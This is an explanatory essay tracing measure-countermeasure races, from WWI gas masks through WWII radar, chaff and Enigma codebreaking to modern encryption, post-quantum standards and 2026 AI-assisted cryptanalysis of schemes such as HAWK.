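When the United States entered the war in April 1917, two years after the gas war began, its army had no masks and no plan to make any. American companies hurriedly made 20,088 copies of the Small Box Respirator, but British experts rejected the whole batch because a gas then in use came through the facepiece and the filters would clog. By 1918 American soldiers had working masks, and few of those injured by gas died. But many soldiers had received little training, and gas accounted for 31 percent of all American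 casualties, according to the Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Gas Warfare in World War I*.

### Did the mask neutralize gas?

The Army Heritage Center Foundation reports that historians generally consider gas an ineffective and overrated weapon. It describes a cycle in which each new gas caused panic until training and protective equipment restored soldiers' confidence. Heller, however, finds that the Allies were usually one step behind Germany from 1915 to the end of the war.

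Separating defense from retaliation resolves much of this disagreement, because the Allies usually developed protection against a gas sooner than they used it themselves. Heller mainly describes how long they took to use each gas and work out tactics for it. He puts the delay at six months for phosgene and a year for mustard gas. Six months fits the British, but by his own account the French fired phosgene shells at Verdun only two months after the first German phosgene attack.

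| Gas | First major German use | Protection for British troops | First Allied use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | April 1915 | Improvised within days, treated hood by July 1915 | September 1915 |
| Phosgene | December 1915 | Treated hood already issued, box respirator for all by January 1917 | February 1916 |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | Box respirator for eyes and lungs, no practical suit for infantry | June 1918 |

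The Allies on the Western Front had neutralized gas as a means of gaining territory within about a month of Ypres, since the later chlorine attacks gained almost nothing. Gas continued to help attackers advance elsewhere, as at Riga and against the Italians at Caporetto in October 1917. The box respirator came close to neutralizing the gases that attacked the lungs as a cause of death. The armies together used about 65,000 tons of gas in 1918, compared with 59,000 tons in the previous three years combined. British gas deaths were 17 percent lower in 1918 than in those three years, but hospital admissions were 58 percent higher. At one point in 1918, some 30,000 British soldiers were in hospital with mustard gas injuries.

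German commanders believed that gas still worked in 1918. Jones estimates that half the shells they fired in their spring and summer offensives that year contained it. They may have overrated gas, since armies could seldom observe its effects, but the British hospital figures suggest that they were not entirely wrong.

Germany's technical lead did not win the war. The French began using mustard gas in June 1918 and the British in September, and American factories were about to produce far more. By November Germany was close to the shortage of clean uniforms that Haber had predicted. Both sides entered the next European war with gas and masks, and neither used gas against the other's armies on the battlefield.

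## Radar and its countermeasures, 1935–1945

### Britain's air defense network in 1940

Britain and Germany both entered the Second World War with working radar. A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. An echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from an object 150 kilometers away. British work began in February 1935, when Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that a bomber reflected enough of a BBC transmission for a receiver on the ground to detect it. German engineers developed radar separately. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* gives their Freya set a range of 75 miles and describes their smaller Würzburg as extremely accurate, with a range of 25 miles. The British Chain Home stations were cruder, used fixed steel towers, and could track aircraft only out to sea.

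Britain's advantage lay in how it used radar reports. A Chain Home station telephoned each sighting to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters near London. Staff there compared it with neighboring stations' sightings, threw out mistakes and combined the rest into a single track for each raid. Once the raiders crossed the coast, volunteers of the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear and telephoned in reports. The tracks went on to operations rooms, where plotters moved counters across a map table. A group commander chose which squadrons to send up, and a sector controller steered them toward the raid by radio. Other stations took bearings on the fighters' radio signals, so the controller could see both sides on one map.

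A radar sighting goes out of date quickly, because a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than three miles in a minute. The network got the sighting to someone who could act on it while it was still roughly accurate. Without the network, Fighter Command would have had to keep patrols in the air all day in the hope of meeting the enemy, and it had far too few fighters for that. The RAF had started practicing how to guide fighters from the ground in 1936, before most of the radar stations existed.

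The network was also hard to disable. On 12 August 1940 German bombers attacked several radar stations, but only the one at Ventnor, on the Isle of Wight, stayed out of action for long. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, soon doubted that such attacks were worth the effort. The Germans did more harm by bombing the sector airfields, which held the operations rooms, until they turned to London in September.

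During the day, a controller only had to bring a pilot within a few miles of the enemy, but at night the pilot might not see a bomber until it was a few hundred yards away. The network did little to stop the bombing of London that winter. Fighters needed their own radar to cover the remaining distance, and Germany soon faced the same problem.

### The Himmelbett system and the bomber stream

Early British daylight raids on German naval targets suffered losses of up to 50 percent, partly because Freya radars detected the bombers from 70 miles away. In April 1940 Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, switched to bombing at night. Germany had hardly any night fighters, and in July Göring told Josef Kammhuber to build a night-fighter force.

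Kammhuber's *Himmelbett* ("four-poster bed") system divided the approaches to Germany into boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box a Freya gave early warning, one Würzburg tracked a single bomber, and another tracked a single fighter. A controller watched both positions on a plotting table and talked the pilot close enough to see the bomber. From February 1942 some fighters also carried a small radar, the Lichtenstein, for the last part of the chase. O'Dell reports that the British loss rate, as a share of aircraft sent, rose from 2.5 percent to 3.7 percent that spring, and to about 5 percent from June.

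Even small loss rates added up, because a crew normally had to fly 30 operations before it could rest. If 2.5 percent of crews are lost on each operation, 0.975³⁰, or 47 percent, complete all 30. At 5 percent, only 21 percent do. According to O'Dell, RAF studies suggested that losses of 5 percent over three months would reduce a bomber force's effectiveness to an unacceptable level, and that 7 percent would make it ineffective.

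Himmelbett's weakness was that each box could handle only one interception at a time. If an interception took ten minutes, a controller could attempt 42 while bombers trickled through his box over seven hours, but only 15 if they all passed in two and a half hours. The British therefore sent their aircraft along one route, close together in time, in a formation called a bomber stream. Gee, a radio navigation aid that came into full use in March 1942, made this possible by helping crews keep to the route.

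The "thousand-bomber" raid on Cologne on 30 May 1942 took 150 minutes, while earlier raids had lasted more than seven hours. Losses fell from 4.8 percent in the first wave to 4.1 and then 1.9 percent in the next two, which suggests that the bomber stream overwhelmed the defenders. But Germany jammed the Gee navigation system and added radars, and losses averaged 4.5 percent from August to December. An RAF history on ibiblio puts the rate for all of 1942 at 4.1 percent and calls it much too high for an offensive that Britain wanted to expand.

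### Window, and why both sides held it back

Scientists in both countries had noticed that strips of metal could fill a radar screen with false echoes. A radio wave that meets a thin metal strip drives an electric current back and forth along it, and the current sends the wave out again. The effect is strongest when the strip is about half a wavelength long, because the current then swings in time with the wave. The Würzburg operated near 560 megahertz, so

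- its wavelength was 300,000,000 / 560,000,000 = 0.54 meters, and
- the best strip was 0.54 / 2 = 0.27 meters long.

The Lichtenstein, at 490 megahertz, had a wavelength of 61 centimeters, which was close enough for the same 27-centimeter strip to work against it.

A strip reflects far more than its size suggests. By a standard approximation, a half-wave strip tumbling at random has an echoing area of 0.15 times the wavelength squared, here about 0.04 square meters. Two thousand strips, which a crewman could push out of an aircraft in one bundle, would have an echoing area of nearly 90 square meters, comparable to that of a heavy bomber. The British called the strips Window, the Germans called them Düppel, and the modern word is chaff. Missiles later carried chaff and other decoys to confuse missile defenses.

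Neither side used chaff over the other's territory for more than a year after developing it, because the first bombers to drop it would show the enemy how to use it. When Göring saw the results of German tests in 1942, he was so horrified that he banned further experiments, even those meant to find a defense. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the British official history (Webster and Frankland, 1961), explains that the Chiefs of Staff approved Window, as the British called chaff, in April 1942 and then withdrew their permission. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had pointed out that the strips would affect radar in fighters as well as on the ground. Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, feared that German bombers would use them to get past his night fighters.

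By then Window was hardly a secret. People in the RAF gossiped about it, the *Daily Mirror* had published a cartoon alluding to it, and in October 1942 British intelligence considered it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. Henry Tizard, another scientific adviser, thought this settled the argument in favour of using it at once. It did not quite settle it, because an enemy who understands a weapon may still wait for someone else to use it first.

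The stronger argument for using Window was that Britain had far more bombers to protect. In June 1943 the Air Ministry estimated that Germany could send at most 75 to 100 long-range bombers against England in one night, and only 10 to 15 if it had to keep up the attacks. Bomber Command could send more than 700. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, calculated that if both sides had used Window since April, Britain might have saved 230 bombers and Germany 16. In March the Air Staff had estimated that Window would prevent at least 35 percent of the losses caused by the enemy. Webster and Frankland call this optimistic, because it assumed that guns and fighters without radar would hit nothing.

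Practical problems also delayed Window. In April 1943 officials discovered that the Window in production was the wrong size and that there was too little of it. The Chiefs of Staff then decided to wait until Allied troops had landed in Sicily. Meanwhile, according to O'Dell, Britain modified its own radars to make them less vulnerable. At a meeting on 15 July, Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defense, still worried about German retaliation, but Churchill took personal responsibility for the decision to use Window. Bomber Command could use it from 23 July. Webster and Frankland describe the delay of about sixteen months as a last successful bluff by the German bomber force.

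### Hamburg and the German recovery

On the night of 24 July 1943 Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg, and each crew dropped a bundle of Window every minute. Searchlights swung aimlessly, and British listeners heard confused German controllers on the radio. Twelve bombers, or 1.5 percent, failed to return. The loss rate in the six previous heavy attacks on Hamburg had been 6.1 percent, and at that rate 48 aircraft would have been lost. Bomber Command came back three times in the next nine nights. The raids destroyed much of the city and killed roughly 40,000 people.

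| Target and night | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 24 July 1943 | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July 1943 | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July 1943 | 777 | 27 | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August 1943 | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| Berlin, 23 August 1943 | 727 | 56 | 7.7% |
| Berlin, 31 August 1943 | 622 | 47 | 7.6% |
| Leipzig, 19 February 1944 | 823 | 78 | 9.5% |
| Essen, 26 March 1944 | 705 | 9 | 1.3% |
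| Nuremberg, 30 March 1944 | 795 | 95 | 11.9% |

These are Webster and Frankland's figures, except for the number sent to Leipzig, which is O'Dell's. For the third Hamburg raid, Webster and Frankland give 30 losses in one place, but their percentage and their total for the four raids both imply 27.

The Germans recovered when they stopped trying to track single bombers. Window hid each aircraft, but the cloud of echoes showed where the bomber stream was going. By the second Hamburg raid, German controllers were broadcasting a running commentary on the stream's course and height, which fighter pilots used to search for bombers themselves.

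Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, had already been testing one way of doing this, called Wild Boar, before the British used Window. Single-engined fighters without radar waited over the target city and attacked bombers they could see against the fires and searchlights. Crews trained in Himmelbett also joined in. Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers over Berlin on 23 August, its first night of Wild Boar. He said radar had nothing to do with it, and that they saw about twenty bombers in a short time. In the next raid on Berlin, German aircraft dropped white parachute flares from above to light up the bombers.

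Wild Boar lost many aircraft because its single-engined fighters had no equipment for landing in bad weather, and a pilot who could not find a hole in the clouds had to bail out. The Germans therefore relied more and more on Tame Boar, in which twin-engined night fighters followed the running commentary into the bomber stream and attacked it all along its route.

Window's head start was short when measured by total losses. In the Battle of the Ruhr, the campaign just before Hamburg, Bomber Command lost 4.7 percent of its aircraft on major raids. On 17 August, 24 days after the first use of Window, it lost 40 of the 597 bombers it sent to the rocket research station at Peenemünde, or 6.7 percent, though that was a bright moonlit night. Losses averaged 4.1 percent from the first Hamburg raid until mid-November, even though flights were generally longer than before, so Window still gave some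 protection.

Window was especially useful against radar-guided guns. On 24 March 1944, strong winds scattered both the bombers on their way to Berlin and the Window they dropped. Guns seem to have shot down more than 50 of the 72 aircraft lost that night.

### Other reasons for the losses

Comparing Hamburg with Berlin exaggerates how quickly Window lost its value. Hamburg is near the North Sea, but bombers bound for Berlin spent much longer over Germany, so fighters had more time to find them. The weather could matter as much as the route. On 23 August, fog at the German airfields kept many fighters on the ground late in the raid. Without it, Bomber Command might have lost more than the 56 aircraft it did.

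Loss rates varied widely by type of aircraft. Of the 106 Stirlings sent to Berlin on 31 August, 17 (16 percent) failed to return, compared with about 3 percent of the Lancasters. Stirlings could not fly as high, and Window was sometimes thinner at their altitude. The small, fast Mosquito was the safest. Bomber Command lost 10 Mosquitoes on 2,034 night flights to Germany between November 1943 and March 1944, although they often flew in groups too small for Window to protect them.

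Crews also needed experience. *The Bomber War*, published by the Government of Canada, reports that in June 1943, before the RAF began using Window, the Canadian No. 6 Group lost 7.1 percent of its aircraft on night operations, while No. 5 Group lost 3.8 percent. More than half of the Canadian group's airmen had flown fewer than ten operations. Its commander blamed inexperience, and the RAF's operational researchers largely agreed after several studies.

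R. V. Jones, a scientist in British intelligence, thought the time bombers spent over the target was critical. German controllers often guessed the wrong city, and if a raid was short enough, the bombers had gone before the fighters arrived. Early in October 1943, three short raids by smaller forces lost 0.8, 2.7 and 1.2 percent of their aircraft, while raids by 500 or more aircraft lost about 5 percent. Jones recommended smaller, faster raids. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, wanted to drop as many bombs as possible on each target, and concluded from the same nights that deception worked even for large forces. The Government of Canada's historians point out that he had to overlook the losses on some of those raids to reach this conclusion.

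### SN-2, Nuremberg and a captured night fighter

By early 1944 most German night fighters had a new radar, the Lichtenstein SN-2, as a counter-countermeasure. It worked at about 90 megahertz, a wavelength of 3.3 meters, so a strip had to be about 1.67 meters long to resonate. The British were still dropping strips about one-sixth that length, which reflected very little of the SN-2's signal.

The Germans had also learned to follow the bombers' transmissions. A receiver called Naxos picked up H2S, the radar that British navigators used to see the ground, and one called Flensburg picked up Monica, a tail radar that warned crews of fighters behind them. Many German fighters also had guns that fired upward, so they could attack from below, where the bombers' gunners could not see them.

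In January 1944 Bomber Command lost 6.1 percent of the aircraft it sent to Berlin and 7.2 percent of those it sent on major raids against other German cities. From November to March it lost 1,047 bombers in 35 major raids, more than it had available on an average day. It could sustain these losses because factories and training schools replaced them, and its number of aircraft with crews rose from 864 in November to 974 in March. Few crews, however, could expect to survive a full tour. After the Leipzig raid, Harris nearly stopped attacking Berlin, and Webster and Frankland conclude that the Germans had won that battle.

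Bomber Command suffered its heaviest losses of the war in the raid on Nuremberg on 30 March 1944. Bomber Command Museum Archives' *Significant Operations* records 95 bombers lost, 82 of them on the way out or near the target. SN-2 helped the German fighters, but so did the British plan and the weather. The bombers flew almost 250 miles in a straight line, close to two beacons where night fighters gathered, without large diversions. The moon was out, there was little cloud, and the bombers left thick condensation trails. Four nights earlier, with SN-2 already in wide use, Bomber Command had lost only 9 of 705 aircraft over Essen.

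After the Nuremberg raid, Bomber Command turned mainly to targets in France to prepare for the Normandy landings, as the Allies had already planned. Because of this change, nobody found out how long the RAF could have kept attacking distant German cities with such heavy losses.

The British still knew nothing about SN-2 when, early on 13 July 1944, a German pilot flew in the wrong direction and landed at Woodbridge in eastern England, almost out of fuel and thinking he was near Berlin. His Junkers 88 carried both SN-2 and Flensburg, and Aircrew Remembered's *German Ju 88 Lands at RAF Woodbridge* reproduces the intelligence report on it. Inspectors soon measured SN-2's frequency.

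Britain already had a countermeasure to SN-2 in the longer, folded strips of Window it had made for the Normandy landings to imitate fleets of ships on German coastal radar. Bomber Command began dropping them within days. Tests with the captured aircraft showed that Flensburg could detect Monica, the warning device crews had been relying on, from up to 130 miles away. The device had been leading fighters to the bombers, so Harris ordered it removed from all of them.

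From August 1944 to January 1945, losses on the main night raids averaged 1.3 percent. O'Dell believes jamming and deception were the main reason for this low rate. His best evidence comes from June 1945, when the RAF flew eleven mock raids against the German radar network in Denmark, which was intact and still run by its German operators. The operators could never tell a decoy raid from a real one. These trials show that the British could confuse the ground network even when no army had overrun it. But the trials took place in daylight and without night fighters, so they don't show how many bombers the Germans would have shot down.

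By autumn 1944 Germany had also lost its radar stations in France and Belgium, and it lacked fuel to train new pilots. The remaining night fighters were still dangerous when their crews could see. On 16 March 1945, a very clear night, they destroyed 8.7 percent of the 277 Lancasters attacking Nuremberg.

### Germany's use of chaff

German bombers copied the tactic about eleven weeks after Hamburg, as Douglas had feared. On 7 October 1943 they dropped strips 80 centimeters long over England, the right length to jam radar with a wavelength of 1.6 meters. That was close to the 1.5 meters or so used by Britain's older radars, but many British night fighters now had sets that worked at about 10 centimeters and were much harder to confuse with strips of that size.

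Germany also had too few bombers to gain much from chaff. If chaff reduces losses from 6 percent to 2 percent, it saves 28 aircraft in a raid by 700 but only 2 in a raid by 50. A small force also lays a thinner cloud and faces more defending fighters per bomber. In its last large bombing campaign against England, from January to May 1944, Germany lost more than 300 aircraft. Webster and Frankland conclude that the Germans made little effective use of chaff in that campaign or in the Mediterranean, although it helped them surprise the Italian port of Bari in December 1943 and sink many Allied ships.

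### Centimetric radar against U-boats

Radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimeters gave the Allies a longer advantage at sea. German submarines, or U-boats, had to surface to recharge their batteries, and Allied aircraft used 1.5-meter radar to find them at night. In the second half of 1942 Germany gave its U-boats a receiver called Metox, which detected this radar in time for them to dive. In March 1943 British aircraft began using 10-centimeter radar, which Metox could not detect. The new radar depended on the cavity magnetron, which British physicists had developed in 1940 to produce powerful radio waves at short wavelengths.

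Germany lost 41 U-boats in May 1943 and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes. The new radar was only one cause. The Allies also had more escort ships and more long-range aircraft, and they were decoding German messages.

Germany had captured a magnetron before the Allies used the new radar at sea. Bomber Command first used H2S, which contained one, on 30 January 1943, and within days a Stirling carrying it came down near Rotterdam. Göring admitted he had never expected the British to get so far ahead. But the German navy spent months looking for other explanations, including that Metox itself gave off signals that aircraft could follow. U-boats did not get a receiver for 10-centimeter radar until the autumn, and early versions gave little warning. The Allied head start at sea therefore lasted at least six months. German pilots had adapted to Window within weeks,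 using fighters, searchlights and radios they already had, but the navy had to recognize the new radar, design a receiver and fit it to boats scattered across the Atlantic.

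## Making and breaking codes, from Enigma to post-quantum encryption

### How the Bombe attacked Enigma

While Allied aircraft searched for U-boats with radar, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read many of the German navy's orders to the submarines. Anyone with a receiver could pick up those orders, so their secrecy depended on the cipher. In codebreaking, the codebreaker is the attacker and the codemaker is the defender, regardless of which side is on the offensive in the war.

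The German armed forces used Enigma, a cipher machine about the size of a typewriter. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three rotors with scrambled wiring. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and the plugboard by a different path, and a lamp showed the cipher letter. A rotor turned with every key press, so the same letter could come out differently each time. An operator using the same settings could type in the cipher text and read the original.

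An army operator picked three rotors from a set of five, set each to one of 26 positions, and connected ten cables on the plugboard. That gave

- 60 rotor orders,
- 26³ = 17,576 rotor positions, and
- about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ ways to connect the cables,

or 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings in all, which is about 2⁶⁷. Nobody could try them one by one. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had worked out the wiring of the rotors in 1932, and Poland shared its methods with Britain and France in July 1939. Alan Turing then designed the Bombe, an electromechanical machine that began work in March 1940 and that his colleague Gordon Welchman soon improved.

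The Bombe needed a guess at part of the message, which the codebreakers called a crib. Many German messages contained predictable phrases, such as *Wettervorhersage*, "weather forecast". Because of the reflector, Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so a codebreaker could slide the crib along the cipher text and reject any position where a letter in the crib lined up with the same letter in the cipher text. For a 16-letter crib, this eliminates 1 − (25/26)¹⁶, or 47 percent, of the wrong positions.

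The next step was to look for loops. Suppose the guess and the ciphertext pair A with B at one place, B with C at another, and C with A at a third. The codebreaker assumes a rotor setting and also assumes that the plugboard connects A to K. Following K through the rotors at the first place gives the letter connected to B. Following that letter at the second place gives the letter connected to C, which must lead back to K at the third. If it leads anywhere else, the assumption about A is wrong. If all 26 possible assumptions about A are wrong, so is the rotor setting.

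A wrong assumption has about a 1 in 26 chance of surviving one loop. With three loops, about 26 × (1/26)³ = 1/676 of the wrong rotor settings survive, or 26 out of 17,576, few enough for people to check. The Bombe tested all 26 assumptions at once and took about 20 minutes to search one rotor order. The loops made it unnecessary to search the plugboard's 2⁴⁷ arrangements, so the Bombe had to search only the 60 × 17,576 rotor settings, about 2²⁰.

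When the codebreakers lacked a good guess, the RAF sometimes laid mines in a chosen place so that German ships would report its map reference. The staff called this "gardening".

### Two navies reading each other's messages

German naval codebreakers, the B-Dienst, were meanwhile reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, Canadian and American navies used for Atlantic convoys. A clerk replaced each word with a four-digit number from a codebook, then added another number from a long table, without carrying digits. If two clerks used the same part of the table, a codebreaker could subtract one message from the other to cancel out the added numbers. For example, adding 5906 to 4721 and to 1138 gives 9627 and 6034. Subtracting without borrowing gives 3693 for both the original pair and the enciphered pair. The Allies sent so many messages in this cipher that such overlaps were common. At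 its best, the B-Dienst could read about 80 percent of the messages it intercepted, though often too late to use them.

On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor, whose 26 possible positions multiplied the work of the Bombes, Bletchley Park's codebreaking machines, by 26. Over the next ten months Bletchley Park found the U-boat settings for only three days' messages, and each day's settings took six Bombes about 17 days to find. U-boats sank more than 1,000 ships in 1942, partly because of this loss of intelligence, but also because many of them were sailing alone off the American coast.

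Bletchley Park recovered because of a captured codebook. On 30 October 1942, three men from HMS *Petard* boarded the sinking U-559 in the Mediterranean and passed out its papers. Two of the men drowned. The papers included the code for short weather reports, which operators sent with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, so that the machine behaved like the older three-rotor machine. The codebreakers could now guess the text of these reports, use three-rotor Bombes to find most of the day's settings, and then try the 26 positions of the fourth rotor. They were reading U-boat messages again on 13 December.

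British codebreakers lost the ability to read U-boat messages again on 10 March 1943, when Germany changed the weather code, and took nine days to regain it. During those nine days, the B-Dienst helped U-boats find convoys HX 229 and SC 122, which lost 22 ships. Decrypted German messages eventually convinced the Admiralty that Naval Cypher No. 3 was insecure, and it replaced the cipher in June. The blackout of 1942 had probably prolonged the leak, since the messages the British could not read were the ones most likely to reveal it. From that summer, the U.S. Navy built more than a hundred fast four-rotor Bombes, and Germany never again shut the Allies out of the main U-boat cipher for long.

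### Keeping success secret

The first British bombers to drop chaff showed the Germans how it worked, but codebreaking leaves no such trace. The victim can only infer it from setbacks, such as its ships meeting the enemy too often or enemy convoys escaping too often, and these always have other possible explanations.

Britain took care to supply those explanations. When a decrypted message revealed the location of a supply ship, the British often sent an aircraft over it before attacking, so that the ship's crew would report being seen. Only a few commanders received the decrypts, through special units that controlled how they were used. Under these rules, commanders sometimes had to pass up a target because they lacked a cover story.

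Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected several times that the enemy was reading his messages. Each time, German signals experts investigated and declared Enigma secure, partly because it had so many settings. In 1943 the German navy blamed radar for losses that codebreaking had also helped cause. Allied secrecy was not perfect. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* printed a story implying that the U.S. Navy had known Japan's plans before the Battle of Midway, but Japan seems not to have noticed.

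Bletchley Park read the German air force's Enigma almost continuously from 1940 until the end of the war, whereas chaff paralyzed German night fighters for only a few weeks. The German navy's fourth rotor was an effective countermeasure, but the navy adopted it as a precaution, without knowing how the Bombe worked. If it had known, it could have stopped sending the weather reports that exposed the rest of its traffic. The British government kept the codebreaking secret until 1974.

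### Why longer keys favor the defender

Until the 1970s, governments employed most of the world's experts on ciphers. In 1976 the U.S. government approved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that anybody could examine, for its unclassified data, and banks soon adopted it. The same year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over an open line. British government mathematicians had discovered much the same thing a few years earlier and kept it secret. These methods, called public-key cryptography, later made it possible to buy things safely on the internet.

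A modern key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. An attacker with no better method has to try every key, and each added bit doubles the number of keys while adding little work for the defender. AES, the cipher that replaced DES in 2001, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires about 40 percent more computing from the defender but gives the attacker 2¹²⁸ times as many keys to search.

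DES had a 56-bit key, or 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. Diffie and Hellman complained in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. It tried about 90 billion keys a second and was lucky to find the right one after a quarter of them, since a full search would have taken

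- 7.2 × 10¹⁶ / (9 × 10¹⁰) = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

A 128-bit key has 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, times as many possible values as a 56-bit DES key. The machine that broke DES in 1998 would need 1.2 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. A machine a billion times faster would still need 120 billion years, almost nine times the age of the universe. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a full search would not become as cheap as it was for DES in 1998 until 2142. The cost-exchange ratio, the defender's cost divided by the attacker's, is therefore practically zero.

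This arithmetic holds only if the attacker has no shortcut. Enigma had over 2,000 times as many settings as DES had keys, but the Bombe made most of them irrelevant. German investigators who trusted Enigma because of its huge number of settings had not accounted for such a shortcut.

### The hidden head start behind DES

IBM designed DES with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the cipher's substitution tables, whose design IBM would not explain. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a new kind of shortcut called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the two results in each pair. If some difference between the results appears more often than it would by chance, it reveals part of the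 key.

This method quickly broke several other ciphers, but it worked poorly against DES. Even the best version of the attack required 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, about 140 trillion, which no real user would encrypt for an attacker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. They had kept it secret at the NSA's request, because the method would work against many other ciphers.

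IBM and the NSA therefore had a head start of about sixteen years over public researchers, and everyone who used DES benefited without knowing it. The secret presumably also helped the NSA read ciphers whose designers didn't know about the attack. The agency did not want DES to be as strong as possible, since it had pressed for a shorter key. The designers apparently missed another shortcut, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It needed only 2⁴³ messages, but exhaustive search was still the more practical way to break DES.

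### Ways around the mathematics

Attackers who could not try every possible 128-bit key found other ways to read messages, and some exploited mistakes in how programmers had implemented good ciphers. In 2006 a developer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed code that supplied random numbers. For almost two years, affected computers picked each new key from only 32,768 possibilities for its type, so a key that should have taken longer than the age of the universe to find took minutes or hours.

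Others stole keys directly. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed in 2014, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recalls a Bloomberg report that the NSA had used the bug for at least two years, which the agency denied. In 2011 an employee of the security company RSA opened an infected spreadsheet, and the intruders took secret data behind the small devices that generated login codes for its customers.

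Rigged equipment was at least as useful. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss firm Crypto AG in 1970 and sold weakened cipher machines to governments around the world. In 2020 French police put malware on the phones of EncroChat, an encrypted network popular with criminals, and read messages on the handsets. AI has since made it much easier to find software flaws that allow such attacks. Good ciphers still helped defenders by forcing these attackers to compromise particular machines or companies, when they might otherwise have read everyone's traffic.

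### Quantum computers and recorded traffic

Unlike symmetric ciphers, public-key cryptography depends on the difficulty of a specific mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number (in RSA) or a related problem about points on an elliptic curve. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both efficiently.

Longer keys help little against Shor's algorithm. With ordinary methods of arithmetic, doubling the length of an RSA key multiplies the work by roughly eight for both the quantum attacker and the key's owner. AES is much less vulnerable. The best general quantum search reduces the work of finding a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, and a 256-bit key restores the margin. But most internet connections use public-key methods to agree on the AES key, so an attacker who can break those methods does not need to attack AES.

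No one has yet built a quantum computer large enough to do this, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA press release of 2 December 2026 in which the agency says adversaries are already doing so. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed adding the time that data must stay secret to the time needed to switch to new encryption. If these are 20 years and 5 years, the defender is already too late if a suitable quantum computer is less than 25 years away. A defender cannot protect a message that the enemy has already copied, whereas Bomber Command could still reduce its losses after it learned about a new German radar.

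The defenders started early, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, asking for quantum-resistant designs in 2016. It published its first standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who sent something. The head of the project told Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, that every round of evaluation eliminated at least one candidate because of newly found flaws. One candidate, SIKE, had survived for years until 2022, when two researchers broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

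Adoption has been uneven. By late 2025, more than half of the web connections that people made through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used post-quantum key agreement. Post-quantum signatures lagged because they seemed less urgent, since a forger has to break signatures while they are still in use. The U.S. government planned to complete its own switch by 2035 but has since moved the date to 2030.

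### What AI found in 2026

In July 2026 AI began to find the kind of shortcuts that had once taken experts years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found programming errors in encryption libraries, found flaws in the algorithms themselves. The more serious flaw was in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. The search took about 60 hours, and each of the July discoveries cost roughly $100,000, according to *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026).

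For HAWK-256, a small version meant for testing, the attack cut the work of finding a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. The attack has shown less against larger keys than headlines about halving HAWK's strength suggest. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits of security, down from 128, and possibly as few as 81. Even 108 bits is far too many to search. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review, and Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that its designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. No one relied on HAWK yet, so it did not have to be replaced.

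Mythos Preview also made a known attack on AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster, mainly by removing a step that required 256 guesses. The attack works only on a version of AES cut down from ten rounds to seven, so it does not threaten the real cipher. Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack may matter more. That failure is some reassurance about AES, though one model's search cannot rule out a stronger attack.

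Other results concerned designs that few people use. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, quotes an abstract reporting that models found a way to recover keys from a cipher called SpoC and an error in the security proof of another scheme, KINDI, neither of which is a standard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to attack published constructions and found failures in eight. In a voting protocol, for instance, voters could prove how they had voted, which makes vote-buying possible. In every case the fault lay in how the designers had built on the underlying hard problem, which was itself intact.

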